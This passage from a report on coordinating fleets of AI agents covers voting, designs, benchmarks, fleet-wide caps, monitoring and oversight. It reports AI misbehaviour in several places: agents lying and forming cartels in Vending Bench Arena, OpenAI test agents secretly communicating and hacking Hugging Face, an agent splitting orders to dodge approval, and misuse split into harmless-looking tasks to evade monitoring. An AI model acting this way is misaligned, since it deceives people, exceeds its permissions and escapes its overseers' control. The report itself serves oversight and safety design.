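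*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), a voting design for firms, assumes that errors are independent because each run uses a different random seed and temperature. If errors were independent, five voters that are each wrong 5% of the time would produce a wrong majority in about 0.1% of cases. If a tenth of the errors were shared, the figure would be at least 0.5%. Independence looks doubtful for copies of one model, given the correlation Chen found within model families. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) shows mathematically that if errors remain correlated, adding voters does not guarantee a more reliable majority.

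Ordinary software should collect and count the votes, because language models are unreliable at reaching agreement through discussion. In theory, a group can always agree if fewer than a third of its members are faulty, but *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) found that prompted language models can fail to agree even when the faulty share is well below a third. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents keep revising their answers as they read one another's reasoning, so a majority in one round may be gone in the next. Each agent should therefore submit its vote before it can read the others'.

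Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Votes for "restart the database" or "leave it running" are easy to count, but if three agents are asked how much capacity to order, they might answer 90, 100 and 500 units. No answer has a majority, so the software can take the middle value, 100. As long as two of the three answers are sensible, the middle one cannot be far wrong, however extreme the third is.

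## Central, decentralised and mixed designs compared

Voting needs a program to count the votes, and claiming needs a database to put the claims in order, so even a fleet without an orchestrator depends on something central. Firms can choose how much to put there. Four designs cover most of the range:

| Design | Who decides | What each agent sees | What stops when one part fails |
|---|---|---|---|
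| Independent agents | Each agent, alone | The signal, but not the other agents | Only the failed agent's own work |
| Peers with shared state | Each agent, by claiming tasks | The shared state, including other agents' claims | One task if an agent fails, all new claims if the shared state fails |
| Central orchestrator | The orchestrator | Whatever the orchestrator passes on | One task if a worker fails, all new work if the orchestrator fails |
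| Planners with separate workers | Planners create tasks and workers carry them out | Planners see a whole area, workers only their own task | One task if a worker fails, new tasks in one area if a planner fails |

Suppose ten agents again face a shortage of 100 units of capacity, and each would order enough on its own to cover all of it. Independent agents order 1,000 units in total. The other three designs can keep the total at 100, because one peer claims the incident, the orchestrator assigns it to one worker, or a planner writes a single task for it. But if a firm has several planners, two of them can each write a task for the same shortage, which again leads to duplicate orders.

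An orchestrator can also keep the combined gain, K, fixed as workers are added, because it decides the size of the correction once. Central control does not reduce delay, though, so an orchestrator that acts on old data can still cause swings between shortage and surplus. If it misreads the dashboard, it misdirects every worker at once.

The orchestrator's speed also limits the size of the fleet. If it needs 30 seconds to assign a job and a worker needs five minutes to do it, the orchestrator can keep only ten workers busy. Planners ease this problem by queuing tasks ahead of time, and a firm can add more planners.

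### Comparing designs on a fixed budget

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. It used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, none newer than 2025, and gave every design the same prompts and tools and roughly the same total budget. The independent agents worked alone, and a program joined their answers without checking them. The peer agents debated in rounds, each reading what all the others had written, instead of claiming tasks from a shared list.

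The table shows the average share of tasks completed on five of the six sets:

| Tasks | One agent | Independent agents | Debating peers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 61% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 35% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 66% | 62% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 33% | 28% |

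Teams helped most in financial analysis, where the work divides into separate parts. One agent could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator combined their findings. In crafting, by contrast, each step depends on the one before. An agent working alone looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the object. In the team, the orchestrator assigned the recipe lookup, the inventory check and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting needed one.

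The office tasks, which involve 16 tools, come closest to business operations. The designs performed about equally on them, except that independent agents did worse. On the sixth set of tasks, which involve working at a computer's command line, an orchestrator lowered the success rate from 34% to 28%.

The fourth kind of team had an orchestrator whose workers could also message one another. It took 44 turns of reasoning per task, compared with 26 to 28 for debating peers or a plain orchestrator and seven for a single agent. It also had by far the highest rate of coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, at 12.4% compared with 1.8% for a plain orchestrator.

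Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, debating peers 7.8 times, an orchestrator with messaging between workers 5.1 times and a plain orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, so they don't mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. Measured by failed tasks, the ratio is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent agents failed 63% of tasks on average and single agents 53%, a ratio of 1.18.

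The larger figures also did not predict success once the analysis accounted for other differences between designs. Each design has only one value for all six task sets, so the data can hardly separate the effect of amplified errors from that of other differences, such as extra messages.

Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents stop helping once a single agent can complete about 45% of the tasks. The evidence is mixed. The threshold was correct for 15 of 16 pairs of model and task set, but the effect was not statistically significant in a stricter test. The office tasks are also an exception, because debating peers slightly outperformed a single agent that already completed 63% of them.

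In the same study, doubling the size of a team roughly tripled the number of turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building applications used the fewest tokens per agent at about eight agents. Above that size, both tokens per agent and total tokens increased.

### Who decides and who sees what

Peers may do better if they share state instead of debating. Mao and colleagues tested their system, in which peers claim tasks and post findings to a shared record, against a single agent and against a main agent that hands out work to subagents. Each cell gives the success rate, time and cost per task for ten long tasks, averaged over three runs:

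| Tasks and model | One agent | Main agent with subagents | Two peers | Four peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line, GPT-6 Astra | 72%, 27 min, $9 | 72%, 20 min, $26 | 85%, 17 min, $14 | 82%, 13 min, $24 |
| Command line, Claude Opus 5.5 | 82%, 131 min, $20 | 80%, 139 min, $31 | 93%, 65 min, $18 | 89%, 53 min, $30 |
| Programming, GPT-6 Astra | 88%, 17 min, $9 | 90%, 16 min, $25 | 98%, 13 min, $17 | 90%, 12 min, $31 |
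| Programming, Claude Opus 5.5 | 72%, 50 min, $12 | 50%, 57 min, $20 | 88%, 33 min, $12 | 91%, 32 min, $24 |

Two peers were faster and more successful than either alternative in every row, although a single agent already completed 72% to 88% of the tasks, well above the 45% threshold. The models were newer than in the earlier study, the tasks longer and the budgets far larger. Teams in that study had about 4,800 tokens to share on each task, whereas the two peers here spent $12 to $18.

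A main agent can spend much of its time waiting for subagents. In one task, building the parts of a retro games console, it spent 73% of its time waiting, and four peers finished 5.5 times sooner. But the 50% in the bottom row is partly due to a default setting in Claude Code, which shuts down subagents once the main agent has waited ten minutes for them. This often left a run with no answer to submit.

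Groups of four peers were faster than groups of two, but less successful in three of the four rows. In the groups of four, each peer took more of its solution from the others, so a defect in one shared part could spoil several solutions.

Decentralisation may not explain the peers' apparent advantage in these results, because the designs differ in two ways. The peers have no main agent, and they also see more, including one another's current tasks, partial results and dead ends. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue that most comparisons have this flaw. They rely on a theorem by Ao and colleagues, which states that if two designs differ in both structure and available information, comparing their results cannot show which of these caused the difference.

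Further tests by Mao and colleagues help separate the two. When they hid from each peer what the other was working on, two peers took 15% to 22% longer than a single agent, even though there was still no main agent. When direct messages replaced the shared record, two peers were about as fast as one agent. So the speed depended on what the agents could see. An orchestrator that showed its workers the same record might be just as fast, but none of the systems in the comparison did that. Success fell by at most 3.3 points in these tests, so most of the 12- to 13-point gain on the command-line tasks probably came from something else.

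Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also ran their own test, which held information constant. Five arrangements of agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, forecast the answers to 100 prediction-market questions with the same tools and prompts and no web search. Three of the five predictions about how the arrangements would differ came true, but no difference between any two arrangements was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The total amount of reasoning also varied between arrangements, so even a clear difference might have come from extra computing.

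A firm can therefore decide separately who assigns the work and who sees the data. In the Beer Game, for instance, a central component that passed customer demand to every agent lowered costs, and the agents still decided what to order.

### Sharing how a decision would change

Agents that see only one another's decisions can still get the total wrong. If ten agents each announce an order for 100 units, each may see the other nine orders and cancel its own, leaving the firm with none. Knowing how the others would respond to a change would help them.

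Chopra, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Ripple Effect Protocol*, propose that agents share this information, which they call a *sensitivity*. An agent that orders 120 units might add that it would order 15 more if demand rose by 10%, and five fewer if its supplier had more capacity. The protocol works in rounds:

1. Each agent collects the decisions and sensitivities of its neighbours, the agents with which it has a direct link.
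2. It makes its own decision and writes its own sensitivity, in words or numbers.
3. Software or a language model combines the neighbours' sensitivities and adjusts a few figures that guide the agent's next decision, such as its target stock.
4. If the whole group has to agree on one answer, the software takes the median of the agents' figures.

If θ is one of those figures, η is the step size and g is the combined signal from the neighbours, the adjustment is

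θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηg(t).

Agents could overshoot if the step size is too large, because it works much like the gain in the capacity example. In that example, an agent's sensitivity to the shortage is its share, k. Ten agents that each report k = 1 could add these values to get K = 10, and each could then cut its order to 10 units.

Chopra and colleagues compared the protocol with agents that shared their decisions and reasons but no sensitivities. In a Beer Game where demand doubled in round 4, the protocol cut the total cost from $7,300 to $4,251, and orders settled within three or four rounds instead of more than ten. With purely numerical sensitivities, the cost was $4,680, so most of the saving did not depend on language. In a fishing game with 12 companies, the protocol kept the fish stock viable for two more seasons but did not prevent its collapse. When 20 agents had to agree on a time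 and price for a film, agreement reached 70–75%, compared with at most 35% without the protocol.

These results come from three to five trials per setting with one small model, Claude 3 Haiku. All the agents cooperated and acted in synchronised rounds, so each had to wait for the slowest. With 200 agents, waiting took up 59% of the running time. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the design from the effect of information, since the protocol gives agents both extra data and adjustable targets.

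Sensitivities are useful only if agents then act on them as stated. This is uncertain, because the weaker agents in the minority-game pilot hardly followed the random numbers they cited.

### Planners and workers in practice

According to Lin, after its problems with locks, Cursor let agents read the shared state freely and rejected an agent's change only if the state had changed since that agent last read it. This was more reliable, but the agents still avoided hard tasks. Cursor then replaced equal agents with separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Each worker took one task and finished it without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue.

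With this design, hundreds of workers wrote a web browser of more than a million lines in about a week, with few conflicts. The browser was far from finished. Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as writing that it "kind of works". Cursor had also tried a separate agent to control quality and resolve conflicts, but found that it caused more bottlenecks than it solved.

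Cursor's design and the orchestrator whose workers message each other both mix central and decentralised control. But Cursor removed the links between workers, which may be why its design could grow so much larger. Lin gives no measurements that show whether this is the reason, and considers the prompts more important than the models or the surrounding software.

Anthropic used a lead agent and a shared database on a larger scale. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how one lead and 999 helpers wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Anthropic told the lead to split up the problem and assign the parts. At 30 seconds per helper, the lead would have needed over eight hours to assign everyone a first task, but agents could also claim tasks through the database, where they shared notes and recorded finished work. Each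 agent had its own virtual machine. When agents had shared one machine, more than half of the runs with 100 agents ran out of memory, disk space or processing power and had to stop or restart.

An earlier team of dozens of agents, directed by a researcher, had taken 11 days to prove the theorem. The new team used a third as many output tokens, and its proof was a seventh as long. But it ran on a different model and started with 47 intermediate results from the earlier proof, so the comparison can't show how much the design contributed. The earlier project gives a better indication of how design matters. Its first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, and a shared graph of the statements still to be proved solved this.

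The task also suited a large team unusually well, because a program checks every proof and two helpers who prove the same statement only waste tokens.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests why a hierarchy may help. Agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, making a clear request and getting a clear result. They do less well as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

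But orchestration has its own faults. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 944 reports of multi-agent problems from 21 open-source projects. Problems with orchestration and execution were the most common type, which is unsurprising because many of these projects exist to orchestrate agents. The most frequent causes were the workflow, the connections to tools and the agents' memory. In one report, a manager agent passed on structured data where the software expected plain text.

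Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a broader analysis of more than 1,600 agent logs, which attributed 79% of failures to specification and coordination problems rather than model limitations. Those logs came from programming, maths and general tasks, so the share could be quite different in business operations.

### Which tasks suit which design

Most of these tests check whether the final answer is right or the code works. They do not count how many times a team took the same action. Duplication matters little when four agents all find the same company report, but a lot when all four order the same stock. The Beer Game and the fishing game do measure combined effects, but only in simulations.

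Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026) describes a run in which fifty agents shared a Minecraft world for three hours with the goal of building a thriving civilisation. They could message one another and share files. Within 90 seconds, they had cut down almost every tree within reach of their starting point. A hierarchy then formed, based on the order of names in the agents' directory. Ada, the first on the list, wrote a plan for the colony, and others asked her for approval. The run had no orchestrated version for comparison, but it suggests that a firm could come to depend on a leader that nobody chose.

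One agent is usually best for work in which each step depends on the last, such as tracing a single fault. Peers with shared state are better for long jobs with separate parts that software can check. Planners and workers make sense when a project is large and nobody can tell at the start how to divide it. Independent agents mainly suit actions that are safe to repeat, such as raising an alarm, or sites that must keep working when the network fails.

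An orchestrator is useful for combining several findings into one answer. It is also the safest of the four designs for actions that add up, such as refunds and stock orders, because one component can control the total. This is a judgement based on how the designs work, since none of these studies tested it on a live business.

A firm can also use different designs within one job. When capacity runs short, peer agents could investigate the causes in parallel and add their findings to a shared list without having to agree with each other. A single orchestrator, or an ordinary program, could then decide how many servers to start.

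## Fleet-wide limits, testing and human oversight

Without an orchestrator to decide how many servers to start, a firm needs some other limit on the total. The easiest limit to set is a cap on each agent, but the possible total still rises with the number of agents. If each agent may add up to 100 units of capacity, ten agents can respond to a shortage of 100 units by adding 1,000, and twenty agents can add 2,000.

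Approval rules have the same weakness. If a manager has to approve every order above $10,000, ten agents can spend nearly $100,000 on one problem without approval by each ordering $9,999 worth of equipment. This can happen without any agent trying to avoid the rule, although an agent might also avoid it deliberately. In an invented example from 2025, Reid and colleagues describe a stock agent that splits large orders into purchases of $9,999 after a finance agent starts requiring approval above $10,000.

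### Capping the total

A fleet-wide cap limits the agents' combined actions. For a shortage of 100 units, the cap might be 120 units. The firm can enforce it with a shared counter or divide it among the agents in advance.

A *shared counter* records how much of the 120 units is left. An agent has to reserve units before it orders them, and the database checks and updates the record in a single step, as it does for claims on tasks. If every agent wants 100 units, the first gets 100, the second gets 20 and the others get none. But every agent now depends on the counter. If it fails, the ordering software has to either block every order or let orders through uncounted.

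A counter also favours whichever agents act first. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of agents that share a daily allowance of credits for calls to other software. Each agent does best by using credits whenever they help with its own task, so the credits run out early and even the agents that used few have to stop.

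With a *divided quota*, each of the ten agents may add 12 units, for a total of 120. Like the refund allowances, this needs no communication, but if an agent does not respond, its share goes unused. If only three agents detect the shortage, they can add just 36 units. The fleet can cover the whole shortage only when at least nine agents respond. If each agent independently has a 90% chance of responding, that happens only 74% of the time.

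A firm can also combine the two, for example by giving each agent six units and keeping 60 in a shared reserve:

| Limit | Most that ten agents can add | Most that three agents can add | Most that ten can add if the counter fails and blocks orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units per agent | 1,000 | 300 | No counter |
| Shared counter of 120 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 12 units per agent | 120 | 36 | No counter |
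| 6 units per agent and a shared reserve of 60 | 120 | 78 | 60 |

A divided quota works only if the number of agents is fixed. If an agent can start sub-agents, they must share its 12 units, or each new copy raises the total by 12. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues suggest narrowing an agent's authority each time it delegates, capping the number of sub-agents, and setting time limits so that sub-agents do not run indefinitely after their supervisor stops.

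### When a cap blocks a response the firm needs

If demand really jumps by 500 units, a cap of 120 units per incident leaves the firm 380 short. A cap of 120 units every ten minutes lets the fleet close the gap with its fifth batch, 40 minutes after the first. However, the fleet can also keep adding 120 units every ten minutes in response to a false signal until someone notices.

The Beer Game's budget caps involved the same trade-off, and no single limit avoids it. A firm can limit changes in only one direction, as Amazon did with the removal of capacity. It can also set limits in stages. The fleet might add up to 120 units by itself, up to 300 if a second, independent data source confirms the shortage, and more only with a person's approval.

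For markets, Reid and colleagues also list a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and its action, which gives others time to respond and is meant to damp feedback. Inside a firm, the added delay could instead make a stable fleet oscillate. It is safe only if the agents can see pending orders and subtract them from new ones, or if they stop ordering until the delay is over.

### What to monitor

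One agent's log can look perfectly normal during an amplified response, so the firm has to measure the fleet as a whole.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Total action per signal | Add up all orders with the same incident number and divide by the shortage | A ratio above 1.2, if the cap is 120 units for a shortage of 100 |
| Rate of change | Track capacity added and released per minute | The fleet keeps switching between adding and releasing while demand is steady |
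| Agreement between agents | Divide the variance in how many agents act by the variance expected if they were independent | A ratio of 2.8 for ten agents, which means ρ = 0.2 |
| Age of data | Measure the time from the oldest reading an agent used to the moment its action takes effect | Three steps or more, if K = 0.5 |

The first measure is the most useful because it shows the excess directly, whatever the cause. It requires every order to carry an incident number. Reid and colleagues also recommend a separate, lasting identity for each running copy of an agent, so that investigators can tell ten identical agents apart.

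Agreement is harder to interpret because agents sometimes should agree. Ten agents should all conclude that a dead server is dead, for example. High agreement is worrying mainly when they should differ, such as when they choose between equally good servers. Low agreement doesn't prove safety either, as the agents with "optimist" prompts showed.

Totals can also reveal misuse that is invisible in individual actions. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026) describes how a hacking group used Anthropic's Claude for an espionage campaign by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch it.

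### Testing the whole fleet

A test of one agent shows its own share of the correction, k. To measure the combined gain, K, the firm has to give the same signal to all the agents at once. One way is to replay a past incident in a sandbox:

1. Restore the shared data as it stood when the incident began.
2. Start every agent with the model, prompt and tools it will have in live use.
3. Show all of them the shortage at the same moment, and record the total they order.
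4. Repeat the test with the data one, three and five steps old, and with half and twice as many agents.

The sandbox needs a dashboard that updates in response to the agents' orders. A recording would keep showing the shortage no matter how much they ordered, making even a well-behaved fleet look dangerous.

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues advise repeating each simulation and rewording the prompts slightly to see whether the fleet's behaviour changes. They also recommend provoking failures, since ordinary runs may miss the rare ones. The 2026 report lists faults to introduce, including delayed replies, contradictory tool results and corrupted outputs. The tester then measures whether the fleet contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers from it.

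Simulations leave out much of the real world, so the 2025 report proposes multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. It advises using a larger factor for more complex settings but gives no figures. The method doesn't work if the simulation produces no failures, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. A firm could instead start from the highest failure rate consistent with its results. After 300 runs without a failure, that rate is about 1%, which a safety factor of five would raise to 5%.

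The same report recommends a staged release, from simple simulations to a sandbox, then a small pilot, then full use with monitoring. It warns that people often supervise a pilot more closely than the final system, which can hide coordination problems. The size of the pilot matters just as much for an amplified response, because a fleet that is stable with two agents may oscillate with ten. The firm should therefore add agents a few at a time and remeasure the total response at each stage.

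Firms cannot rely on AI developers to have done this testing. Anderson argues that current evaluations fail to measure what groups of agents can do or tend to do. The only exceptions in system cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a model, were some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

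Vending Bench Arena shows how useful such tests can be. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds in the Arena. Anthropic attributed this to that training and to some business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left both out of Opus 4.8's training. But because the agents in the Arena are rivals, the test does not show whether agents with the same goal would together order too much.

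### How much of this rests on evidence

The case for fleet-wide caps is partly arithmetic. If ten agents each have a quota of 12, their combined total cannot exceed 120. There is much less evidence on how often fleets need such caps or how well the other controls work.

The Australian report covers something very close to the amplified response, which it calls "destabilising dynamics". In its main example, which is hypothetical, a small price cut sends many shopping agents to one seller, the seller raises its price, and the agents move on to the next. Its real example is the Flash Crash of 2010, which temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off US share values. Trading algorithms contributed to that crash, but they were not language models. On the overuse of shared resources, the report cites simulations in which language models usually exhausted a renewable resource quickly, although they could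 have sustained it.

Reid and colleagues present their controls as options for firms to weigh. In consultations with industry, they found that firms rarely connect agents to one another on purpose, so there are few fleets to study. Firms also have little reason to publish their failures. The business cases in the 2025 report are invented, so they illustrate how a fleet could fail but are not evidence that one has.

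### Following every agent or supervising by exception

Researchers disagree about whether people can supervise a large fleet. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that agents need a human in the loop, which is possible only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". Davenport says nobody could keep track of what a larger group was doing, so the law should ban large swarms.

The main example is an incident at OpenAI, which was testing about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents found a way to exchange some 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anderson adds that some agents justified continuing the attack by pointing out that their peers were doing it. However, OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests and used models that were less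 likely to refuse. The incident is therefore better evidence of what unsupervised agents can do than of whether supervision works.

Davenport is probably right that nobody can follow every action of a large fleet. The consulting firm Accenture and the Wharton School report that the people running agents are already falling behind, according to Lichtenberg's *Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not* (2026). But Davenport offers no measurements for the figure of ten, and the number of agents is a poor guide to the workload. Ten agents that each make a decision every 30 seconds produce 1,200 decisions an hour, which leaves a reviewer three seconds for each, while a thousand agents that each make one decision a day produce about 42 an hour.

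A small fleet is not necessarily safe either. Nine agents, which Davenport's limit would allow, can still order 900 units to cover a shortage of 100. In 2025, four agents in a public experiment called AI Village spent four days looking for a contact list that one of them had invented. According to Reid and colleagues, another agent had created an empty file with the list's name, and the rest took it as proof that the list existed. People followed what the agents were doing and repeatedly told them that the list did not exist, but the search continued until someone stepped in to end it.

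The alternative is to have software enforce limits and approve routine actions, while people handle alerts and exceptions. Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and sending a person any that are irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact. They cite automation research showing that people who approve a constant stream of requests come to trust the system too much and stop checking properly. A person who reviews 12 unusual cases an hour may therefore catch more errors than one who clicks through 1,200 routine ones.

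Human review can be overwhelmed when agents behave alike, because many may request it at once. Suppose one decision in 100 needs review and each review takes five minutes. At 1,200 decisions an hour, that keeps one reviewer fully occupied. If an incident raises the share to one in ten, the firm needs ten reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing the system, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers when requests exceed it. They also suggest adding known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

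The approval software should also group requests by incident and show the total. Ten requests for 100 units can each look reasonable when shown separately, even if together they order 1,000 units to cover a shortage of 100. Grouping would also reduce the number of alerts, which matters because hundreds of alarms helped hide the cause of the AWS outage.

Davenport notes that researchers at Google DeepMind are counting on agents to monitor one another, but admit that how to do this is an important unsolved problem. Anderson recommends that a monitor run on a different model from the agents it checks, ideally one from a different family, because copies of one model may all go wrong together. A cap on total orders avoids this risk because ordinary software can add up the orders.

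For agents that take only a few countable actions, such as starting servers or issuing refunds, supervision by exception is the better choice. A ban based on the number of agents would also rule out useful work that needs little human review, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem by 1,000 agents, in which a program checked every step. Davenport's argument is stronger for agents with broad access to the internet or a firm's systems. Limits cover only the actions that someone thought to list, and a cap on orders would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from finding a way to communicate. Such agents need narrower permissions, and keeping the group small is a sensible precaution until better monitoring exists.

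### Who is responsible when no agent made a mistake

After a failure, investigators usually look for the agent and the step that caused it. Reid and colleagues give three reasons why this search may fail. The records may be incomplete, or complete but hard to interpret, and better record-keeping can help with both. The third reason is that there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. In that case, responsibility lies with the whole set of agents, and investigators can't narrow it down further with better records.

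An agent cannot be held accountable for harm because it has nothing to lose from a fine or dismissal. According to the Australian report, current law attributes harm to a *principal*, the person or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. If one firm runs all ten agents, it is the principal for each, so a supplier complaining about cancelled orders knows to pursue that firm without working out which agent was at fault.

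Whether the firm has to pay is a separate question, and Reid and colleagues leave lawyers and regulators to work out how existing rules apply to agents. If a case depends on whether the firm took reasonable care, the court may focus less on any one agent's order than on the firm's decision to run ten agents without a limit on their combined orders.

Liability is less clear when the agents belong to different firms. If each firm's agents contribute a reasonable share to a harmful total, there may be no main contributor to hold responsible. The report lists this among the gaps that no single firm can close. Firms that trade through a shared platform can at least agree in advance how to divide liability.

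Reid and colleagues recommend assigning accountability in advance to specific roles, such as the owner of the system or of a particular control. For a decentralised fleet, one of those roles should cover the agents' combined actions. If each of ten departments owns one agent, each can truthfully report that its agent ordered the right amount, even if the combined order is too large. The firm therefore needs a named person who sets the fleet-wide cap, has the authority to stop all ten agents and answers for what they order together.
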